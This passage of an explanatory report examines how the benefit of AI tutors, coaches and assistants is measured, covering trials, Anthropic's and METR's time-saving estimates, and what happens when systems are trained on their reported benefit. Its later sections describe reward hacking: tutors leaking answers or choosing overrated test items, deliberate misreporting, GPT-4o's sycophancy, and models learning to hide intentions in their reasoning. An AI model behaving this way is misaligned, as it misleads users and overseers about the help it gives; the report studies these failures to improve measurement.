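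The strongest outcome measures come from a year-long trial that compared an AI-led programme with a human-led one in 368 adults at risk of diabetes (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, 2025). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not the coaches or participants, set the standard for success, which combined weight, blood sugar and physical activity (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People*, 2025). *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* reports that 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-led group met it. Given the uncertainty in the results, the AI programme could still be up to about eight percentage points worse. The trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many people would have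 met the standard anyway.

| Trial | Who set the goals? | Did outsiders rate their difficulty? | Was the main outcome self-reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terblanche and colleagues | Students, before assignment; Vici then helped refine them | No | Yes |
| Schimpf and colleagues (career coach) | Users, with the AI's help in one group | No | Yes |
| Jörke and colleagues | Users, with the AI's help in one group | No | No, for physical activity |
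| Cachia and colleagues | No goals scored | Not needed | Yes |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No goals scored | Not needed | Yes |
| Mathioudakis and colleagues | A public health agency | Not needed, same standard for all | No, at least for blood sugar |

In the table, the AI coaches did better than their comparison groups only on self-reported outcomes. The coaches may change what people report more than what they do, or the difference may come from the choice of comparison groups. The two trials that measured outcomes directly used comparisons that were harder to beat, a well-designed app and human coaches. Alive-PD compared its algorithm with usual care and found a small measured benefit. A trial that compared a current AI coach with no coaching, and recorded both self-rated progress and measured behaviour, could show which explanation is right.

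## How do AI assistants estimate the time and effort they save?

People who use an AI assistant at work mostly want to get a task done, so companies tend to report how much time the assistant saved. To calculate this, they need to know how long the task would have taken without AI. That time is their measure of the task's difficulty, and nobody observes it, because the user did the task only once and had help. Microsoft's assisted hours use a fixed allowance for each action. Other methods estimate a time for each task and then calculate:

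saving = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

If a task takes 30 minutes with AI and would have taken 60 without it, the saving is 50%. If the company estimates the time without AI at 90 minutes instead of 60, the estimated saving rises to 67%, and the minutes saved double from 30 to 60. The recorded time with AI can also be wrong. If the user spent another 15 minutes checking the result and nobody recorded it, the true saving was 25%.

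A speed-up expresses the same figures as the time without AI divided by the time with it. A saving of 50% is a speed-up of 2, and a saving of 80% is a speed-up of 5. Overestimating the time without AI by 50% makes every speed-up 50% too large. As with errors in item difficulty, averaging over more tasks does not remove an error they all share.

### Claude's estimates from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied this calculation to 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Claude itself estimated both times from the transcripts, with a separate prompt for each. The first estimate was how many hours a competent professional would need for the tasks, given the necessary skills, background information and tools. The second was how many minutes the user had spent.

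On average, Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours without AI and that people saved about 80% of that time. The estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In the most extreme cases, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum planning that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI.

Anthropic warns that it cannot account for work outside the conversation, such as checking Claude's answer or turning it into a finished product. The second prompt asked Claude to include time spent running code or carrying out suggestions elsewhere, but a transcript rarely shows how long that took. A saving of 80% on a 1.4-hour task leaves about 17 minutes of work. If the user spent another 20 minutes correcting the result, the saving would fall to 56%.

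The comparison with a competent professional may also be wrong for a particular user. A specialist who does the task every week may be much faster than that professional, and a beginner much slower. The sample covers only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, probably because they expected it to help.

AI fails at some of these tasks. If an attempt with AI takes 30 minutes and fails half the time, and the user then does the task by hand in 60 minutes, the average time is 30 + 0.5 × 60, or 60 minutes. On average the AI saves no time, even though each successful attempt saves 30 minutes. In a follow-up in January 2026, Anthropic estimated success rates as well as speed-ups. It had first calculated that wide use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth. Allowing for failed tasks reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, according to The Decoder.

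### How accurate are the estimates?

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates depended on the wording of the prompt and found that they mostly did not, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. Because consistent estimates can still be wrong, Anthropic also compared them with recorded working times for 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers who had made their own estimates knew the code.

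| | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks by length nearly as well as the developers did. The gap was wider for the logarithms of the times, which reflect how many times longer one task is than another.

Neither correlation can reveal an error that affects all tasks equally. If Claude doubled every estimate of how long a task takes without AI, both correlations would stay the same, but a true saving of 50% would appear as 75%. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate overall. The check also covered only software tasks, and only the time a task takes, not the time saved. Anthropic had no real-world data to validate its estimates for the conversations.

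Claude overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones. Language models similarly rate exam questions within too narrow a range of difficulty. Suppose AI halves the time for two tasks, from 20 minutes to 10 and from eight hours to four. If Claude estimates that they would have taken 40 minutes and five hours without AI, the reported savings are 75% and 20%. If users then moved from short tasks to long ones, the reported savings would fall even though AI still halved their working time. Anthropic considers the estimates useful for tracking changes over time, but they are reliable for this only if the mix of short and long tasks stays similar.

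### Transcripts of coding agents

In February 2026, METR published a similar analysis of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software. The analysis covered 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. To measure how long people worked with AI, METR divided each person's day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents. This method uses actual records, but it misses long stretches in which someone reads code without typing.

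A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results. METR told the model to count as zero any failed or abandoned work and any time spent setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs the agents had introduced. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people.

METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real benefit. It checked the model's estimates against 34 made by its staff. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's but mostly too high, partly because the model often counted work as successful when a user left without complaining. The staff were also estimating, not recording times, so the check could not reveal errors they shared with the model. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had worked on particular days,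 every answer was below the calculated speed-up.

The person with the highest speed-up ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents. Running agents in parallel may have saved this person a lot of time, or it may have encouraged less valuable work. Most of the staff also spent part of the day on other things. In METR's example, someone who codes for four hours with a speed-up of 4 and spends four hours in meetings has an overall speed-up of 2.5.

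### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

METR's calculation counts the full estimated time for tasks that people would never have done without AI. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests (proposed changes to a program) were such tasks, making up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose a person's tasks for a day would have taken ten hours without AI and took two with it, a speed-up of 5. If 47% of the ten hours was for extra work of no value, the two hours produced only 5.3 hours' worth of useful work, and the speed-up falls to 2.7. If the extra work had some value, the real figure is higher. METR did not try to value such work, and cites it as a reason to treat the speed-up as an upper bound.

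Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Examples included interactive data dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic also classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for minor annoyances that people would usually put off. These small fixes can still save many people time later.

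Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, separate the time saved from the value gained. They start from the tasks people did before they had AI (the old tasks) and the tasks they choose once they have it (the new tasks):

speed-up on old tasks = time for the old tasks without AI / time for the old tasks with AI

speed-up on new tasks = time for the new tasks without AI / time for the new tasks with AI

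Under some assumptions, the gain in value lies between the speed-up on old tasks and the speed-up on new tasks. The first understates the gain because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The second overstates it because people would not have spent their time on the new tasks without AI.

In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, with or without AI. Each document takes an hour either way. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The table shows two cases.

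| Time per pull request | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 hour to 30 minutes | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Falls from 5 hours to 1 hour | 67% | 124% | 200% |

In the second case, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests with AI. The same work would have taken 24 hours without AI, three times as long, which gives the gain of 200%. But without AI, the engineer would have written fewer pull requests and would not have worked 24 hours. Estimates based on transcripts use the tasks people do with AI, so they overstate the gain in value even if every time estimate is correct.

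The error can be arbitrarily large for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them easy. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when AI could produce a working one in minutes instead of months. That person had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were worth little compared with the months they would have taken.

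The ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. If they misjudge the speedups, the gain in value can fall outside the range.

People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Even these figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been in METR's first trial.

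### Perceived and measured speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for that trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Before each task was randomly assigned, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their time.

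| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured effect has a 95% range from 2% to 39% more time. With a 19% increase, a task that would have taken 60 minutes without AI took about 71. A programmer who believed that AI had saved 20% would estimate that the same task would have taken 89 minutes without it. Like the students who misjudged their own learning, the programmers had done each task only one way and had to imagine the other.

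They were much better at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, yet they were wrong about whether AI would save time at all. This is a further reason not to rely on the correlations in Anthropic's check, since a person or model can estimate the relative length of tasks fairly well and still be wrong about the saving.

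Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by how long the programmers had expected them to take without it. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages and 19% longer after the adjustment. The forecasts suited this purpose because the programmers made them before knowing whether they could use AI.

Defining tasks in advance also prevents the common error of counting lines of code or pull requests, as earlier studies had done. Those counts can increase because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. In the trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, yet finished their tasks more slowly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a later study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new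 software.

Screen recordings showed some of the work that a chat transcript can miss. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They knew their large, complex projects well, which probably left less for AI to add, so the slowdown may not apply to beginners or new projects. It also doesn't describe current tools, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

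### Missing tasks in the later trial

METR's second trial had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI saved 18% of the time for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% for the 47 new recruits, with a range for the new recruits from 15% less time to 9% more. Both estimates are probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

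Suppose a programmer submits ten tasks to a trial, and each takes 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it. The trial would measure a saving of 10%. If the programmer leaves out an eleventh task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, the trial misses most of the benefit. Across all 11 tasks, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some evidence for this bias. The reanalysis estimates that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. If people kept mostly tasks of this kind out of the trial, the trial's average speed-up would be too low.

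The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk doing important or daunting tasks without AI. Large, open-ended projects also seemed harder to fit into the study, although AI might have helped more with them.

The missing tasks probably lowered METR's estimate of the time saved, but they may have had less effect on its estimate of the value gained. If the programmer in the example would never have spent 20 hours on the extra task, including it would credit AI with saving 18 hours that nobody would have worked. If the task was essential, leaving it out hides a large benefit. METR's data do not show how many of the missing tasks were essential and how many would never have been done without AI.

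AI agents also made working time harder to measure. Some programmers did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how much time a task had taken. If they counted the waiting time in full, the estimated saving would be too small. Some also wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, so the finished work was not always equivalent.

### Later results with a fixed task

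Giving everyone the same task can prevent people from choosing their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

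This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI or to estimate how long that would take. It therefore measures only the advantage of one model over another, and that advantage may be quite different on everyday work than on a single optimisation task.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the output of a whole company. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Measuring the whole company's output avoids counting time saved on work that does not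 improve the models, but it cannot show how much time any particular employee saved.

### Which errors raise the reported benefit?

| Source of error | Usual effect on the reported benefit |
|---|---|
| Estimates of the time without AI are too long, especially for short tasks | Raises it |
| Nobody records the time spent checking and correcting | Raises it |
| The method counts failed tasks as successes | Raises it |
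| The method gives full credit for tasks that people would not have done otherwise | Raises it |
| People use AI only where they expect it to help, and the company applies the saving to all their work | Raises it |
| Estimates of the time without AI are too short for long tasks | Lowers it |
| People withhold the tasks on which AI helps most | Lowers it |
| Keen AI users decline to join a trial | Lowers it |
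| Time spent waiting for an agent counts as work, although the user was doing something else | Lowers it |
| AI improves the quality of the work, and the method counts only time | Lowers it |

Most of the errors in transcript-based estimates raise the reported benefit, while the selection of people and tasks in METR's second trial probably lowered the benefit it reported. Claude's estimated time saving of 80% equals a speed-up of 5 times, and the trial's time savings of 18% and 4% equal speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. We can't treat these as upper and lower limits on one true value, because the people, tasks and tools differed.

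These errors can also change over time, so a rise in the reported benefit does not necessarily mean that an assistant has become more useful. Suppose each user starts making a weekly dashboard that takes half an hour with AI and would have taken ten hours without it. The reported saving rises by 9.5 hours per user per week, even if nobody reads the dashboards. If a company rewarded its assistant for estimated savings, the assistant would get a higher reward by suggesting more dashboards.

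## What happens when a system is trained on the benefit it reports?

Most errors in measuring a system's benefit are accidental. For example, a question may be easier than its rating, or nobody may record the time a user spent checking an AI's work. Training can make these errors systematic, because it changes the system in whatever way raises its score, whether the gain comes from a real benefit or a measurement error.

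### Reward and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever got a high reward. Language models usually get one reward for a whole answer or conversation. The reward may come from users' ratings, from a simple rule (such as whether the final answer is right) or from another model that acts as a judge.

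Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a boat-racing game in which a program earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. The program circled a small area, collected the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. A reported learning gain can fail in the same way because it is also only a stand-in for what the developer wants.

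### The parts of a reported gain

Suppose a tutor tests a user of ability θ at the start and end of a course. If the user gets help worth h logits and the tutor rates the items e logits too hard, its ability estimate is θ + h + e, plus noise. Subtracting the first estimate from the last gives:

reported gain = true gain + (e at the end − e at the start) + (h at the end − h at the start) + noise

If the reported gain is the reward, a logit from any of these terms raises it as much as a logit of learning. Suppose the tutor tries two approaches. The first teaches the user 0.3 logits and ends with accurately rated items, so its reward is 0.3. The second teaches only 0.1 but ends with items whose difficulty the tutor overrates by 0.4, so its reward is 0.5. Training will make the second approach more common, although it teaches a third as much. A hint worth 0.4 logits on the final test would have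 the same effect.

Noise averages out across users if each takes one test at each time point, but not if the system selects which results count. In the earlier ten-item example, the final ability estimate had a standard error of 0.65 logits, so letting users take three final tests and keeping each user's best result would add about 0.55 logits to the average reported gain.

The formula describes one user, but a reward averaged over many users also depends on who those users are. Some would have improved without the tutor, and their real gains also raise the tutor's reward.

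### Choosing the most overrated items

Suppose the tutor can draw the final test from any of 20 groups of items, such as long word problems or questions with diagrams. Its difficulty ratings are right on average, but the errors for individual groups have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. If the tutor picks a group at random, the expected error is zero. But the largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so testing on the group whose difficulty is most overrated adds 1.87 × 0.3, or about 0.56 logits, to the reported gain.

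The tutor can also take its baseline from whichever of another 20 groups of items has the most underrated difficulty. Its estimate of the user's starting ability is then 0.56 logits too low, and the total error doubles to 1.12 logits. For a user who has learned nothing, the tutor would report about as much progress as a real rise from 50% to 75% correct on the same items.

| Groups to choose from at each test | Added by the choice of final test | Added by both choices |
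|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The tutor can learn to favor tests from groups it has overrated without identifying those groups as overrated. Users who take these tests get higher ability estimates, so the tests earn higher rewards and become more common. If 100 users took a ten-item test from each group, chance would move a group's average by only about 0.07 logits, which is small compared with errors of 0.3. About 2,000 users would therefore be enough to find the most overrated group, or one close to it.

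A tutor trained on the benefit it reports can earn reward faster by choosing its final test than by teaching. In the StudyGo experiment, practice within a question set produced a gain of about 0.14 logits, a quarter of what the tutor could gain by choosing the test.

The advantage would shrink on a platform that keeps updating its difficulty ratings, because users would do better than predicted on the overrated group and its rating would fall. This correction would not happen with an AI tutor that writes new items for each user and never compares its ratings with people's answers.

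### Routes for tutors, coaches and assistants

Coaches and assistants can raise their reported benefit in similar ways, even where nobody measures ability in logits.

| Route | System | Why the reported benefit rises |
|---|---|---|
| First test harder than its rating | Tutor | The starting ability comes out too low |
| Final test easier than its rating | Tutor | The final ability comes out too high |
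| Leaked answers or fuller hints | Tutor | Aided results count as the user's own ability |
| Softer goals | Coach | The same behaviour meets more goals |
| Favourable users | All three | People who would have done well anyway make up more of the record |
| Inflated estimates of the time without AI | Assistant | The estimated saving grows although the work takes as long as before |

Developers cannot forbid all of these, because users sometimes need a hint or an easier goal. But the coach gets the same reward whether or not it had a good reason for making a goal easier, so training gives it no incentive to distinguish between the two cases.

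### Drift and deliberate misreporting

In the example of the 20 groups, the tutor's reports become less accurate because of how training selects behaviour, even if the tutor does not intend to deceive. Training makes some tests more common, and the tutor then reports exactly the gain that its difficulty ratings imply.

In deliberate misreporting, unlike drift, the system has information that the gain is small but reports a large one anyway. For example, a tutor might choose items for its students as if their difficulty were 0.5 but enter them in its progress reports at 1.0. This mismatch would be a reason to suspect misreporting, although two parts of the software might also use different estimates by mistake. With drift, the tutor uses the same wrong rating everywhere, so its internal records look consistent even when the reported gain is badly wrong. An inflated gain is therefore not proof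 of dishonesty.

Drift may lead to deceit. The survey of reinforcement learning cites work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit their rewards went on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage. It also cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that heavily penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide them. A developer who had trained a tutor with such penalties could no longer rely on its written reasoning to tell drift from deceit.

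### When users judge the benefit

Some developers ask users whether the system helped instead of measuring their ability. This measure doesn't depend on difficulty ratings, but it is wrong when users misjudge how much they benefited. For example, a tutor trained on the Harvard physics students' ratings would have moved towards lecturing, although the students learned more in active classes.

The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong in training is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because it had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

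OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

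OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. Its explanation of the cause is still tentative because the update combined several changes and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the new reward.

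Experiments show that many people prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, both when they imagined a situation and when they discussed one in a live chat. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the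 most objective advice.

A separate three-week trial by the same team compared people's views of their chatbot with their feelings about the rest of their lives. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and felt no better understood by other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and self-reported, but a company that trained on helpfulness ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version, and those ratings would not have shown the lower social satisfaction.

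Ratings from ordinary use mostly show the same pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

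Among conversations with signs that harm had already happened, approval was well below average where users had made value judgements or taken actions that were not really their own, often with some expression of regret. It was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Users can't mark a system down for harm they don't notice. These are only correlations, and the users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

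Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then supplies the reward in training. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 360 artificial prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, and used the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. A reward with broader aims may therefore be safer than raw thumbs-ups, though it gave little protection in this test.

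### Tutors trained on simulated students

Training a tutor by reinforcement learning takes thousands of conversations, each followed by a test. Few developers could run that many with real students, so most use a language model as the student.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model to tutor another model in mathematics. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem several times, and the tutor's reward was:

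reward = share of correct answers − penalty, if any judge rejected the tutoring

The judges were language models that checked for leaked answers and unhelpful teaching. The table shows the results on 500 new problems with penalties of different sizes.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
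| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor mostly gave the answer away. The student could still see the conversation when trying the problem again, so the reward measured aided performance. Training had raised h in the formula for reported gain.

*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports the same shortcut in a tutor for clinical diagnosis. When an early version of the reward depended on whether the students reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too soon. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable. In response, the developers combined several teaching criteria with a veto on unsafe replies. However, *PEARL* (2026), which also trains tutors on simulated students, warns that when rewards are combined in a simple average, those that vary most can dominate training.

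Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to make leaking useless. They measured the simulated student's success rate before the conversation, so the tutor could not lower the baseline. For the final test, they chose in advance a new problem with the same structure as the one in the lesson and similar difficulty. During the test, they hid everything the tutor had said, so the student could see only its own side of the conversation. The reward was the normalised gain, but a tutor that stated something false or handed over the solution got a fixed penalty instead.

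This design blocks the main ways to produce a false gain, yet the tutor still gave answers away. When Macina and colleagues removed the penalty, it gave the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalty. The simulated gains were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Giving the answer no longer raised the reward, but it did not lower it either, so training did not discourage the habit. The researchers ran each version only once, on their smallest model, so the exact percentages could easily change.

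The reward also did not count any benefit that came after the next problem. The largest trained model stopped assigning independent work, because that work would have helped only after the conversation and its single test had ended.

Leakage is hard to measure, and a penalty for leaking can be no more accurate than the judge that applies it. The same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, leaked the solution in 29% of conversations in the first study and 93% in the second. The two studies used different judges, and the second also counted it as a leak when the tutor left the student only a trivial step.

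In both studies, the student was a language model with fixed parameters rather than a person, so even a perfect score would show only that the conversation helped that model answer a question.

### StudentSim's chess tutor

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic student and asked people to judge the result. The researchers trained a simulator on the recorded moves of 100 chess players. In each round of the tutor's training, the tutor saw a position and a bad move that a player had made there, and gave advice. The simulated player then chose again. The tutor's reward was a score for how much better the new move was, according to the chess engine Stockfish, multiplied by scores for following the intended teaching style and for describing the board accurately.

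Eight competitive chess players rated the advice of three tutors without knowing which was which. One had no reinforcement learning, one was trained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 playing the student, and one was trained with StudentSim.

| Tutor | Advice with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
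| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Raters judged the StudentSim tutor clearly better, but the simulated student may not be the reason. Only that tutor's reward included scores for style and accuracy, and its largest advantages were in accuracy and personalisation, which those scores targeted. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 gave misleading advice slightly more often than the untrained one. The difference is only three responses out of 74, but it is consistent with a reward based on the student's next move and not on whether the explanation was true.

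Nobody measured whether the advice made any chess player better. The reward did not measure lasting learning either, since the simulated player retried the same position while it still had the advice. The simulated player may also be easier to teach than a person. Yang and colleagues trained it to play the engine's recommended move after receiving advice, rather than to copy what real players did after being advised. On new positions, it adopted the correction 91% of the time.

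### Rewards for engagement and teaching quality

Engagement is easier to record than learning, so developers may be tempted to use it as the reward. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) simulated a tutor that could choose between an action that earned 1 point for engagement but taught nothing and one that earned 0.6 points and taught something. After training on engagement alone, the tutor chose the action that taught nothing 99.9% of the time. In a longer simulation with five concepts to teach, it chose such actions 93% of the time, and limits on unproductive teaching reduced this to 30%.

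The researchers built the shortcut into these simulations, so the results show that a system will learn a shortcut that raises its reward, but not how often real engagement rewards contain one. The researchers also report that 26.5% of interactions on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, showed engagement without a gain in mastery. But this figure can include correct answers on skills the student already knew, so it isn't evidence that a trained tutor gamed its reward.

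In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a trained system in real use. Their software chose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for a chatbot, and a language model scored each conversation on 14 signs of good teaching, such as whether the student seemed to understand. With simulated students, the software averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the instructions already in use. In a randomised trial with 359 Dutch high-school students, the software averaged 0.565 and the existing instructions averaged 0.569.

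The advantage had disappeared even on the score used in training. This may be partly because the live version had trained for much less time on simulated students before it began learning from real ones. The software also did not reliably increase the share of students who went on to do exercises, but it shortened the longer conversations by about three turns without lowering their scores.

When a system is trained on the benefit it reports, even a large rise in the reported benefit would need checking. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) cautions that a system trained on a language model's evaluations can learn to fit the evaluator's mistakes.

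### Do imperfect rewards still improve tutors?

No known study has found a trained system exploiting errors in difficulty estimates. The experiments with simulated students could hardly have found this, because the researchers chose the test problems and the tutors could not affect their difficulty. Several of these experiments did find leaked answers, which raise the reported gain in the same way as overestimating a problem's difficulty. It is therefore reasonable to expect a tutor that picks its own tests to exploit difficulty errors, but how quickly or how far is unknown.

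There is a good case for training on imperfect rewards, because an untrained chatbot is a poor tutor and even a flawed reward may improve it. After training with a penalty of 0.5, the mathematics tutor raised its simulated student's success rate by almost three times as much as it had before training, and it leaked slightly fewer answers. The chess tutor's advice became more accurate. The survey of reinforcement learning also cites a proof by Khalaf and colleagues about methods that use a reward to steer a finished model's answers. They proved that as these methods optimize an imperfect reward more strongly, real performance first improves and only later declines. A developer who stopped early enough could keep the improvement.

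The strongest evidence from human participants comes from the Taipei trial, in which students did better on an unaided exam when reinforcement learning chose the difficulty of their practice problems. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, describes developers' choice between frequent rewards during a conversation, which are easy to learn from but also easy to game, and delayed outcomes, which are closer to real learning but noisier and often depend on how good the simulator is.

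How much an imperfect reward helps depends on the size of its errors. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a tutor and keeps the one with the highest reported gain. The versions' true gains have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The table shows the chosen version's reported and true advantage over the average version, assuming the errors are unrelated to how well each version teaches.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Reported advantage | True advantage |
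|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

With errors of 0.3 logits, the company gets a better tutor but reports ten times the real improvement. Reducing the errors to 0.1 would more than double what students gain from the choice, but it would also cut the reported advantage by more than half. A manager who saw only the reports would probably mistake the better measurement for a setback.

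The calculation no longer holds when the behaviour that raises the reward also harms learning, as giving answers probably did in the Turkish trial. Choosing the version with the highest reward can then leave students worse off. The reward looks equally good whether the behaviour helps or harms learning, so the developer has to test some users with items that the system neither chose nor scored to find out which it does.

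## Which checks keep a measure of user benefit reliable under training?

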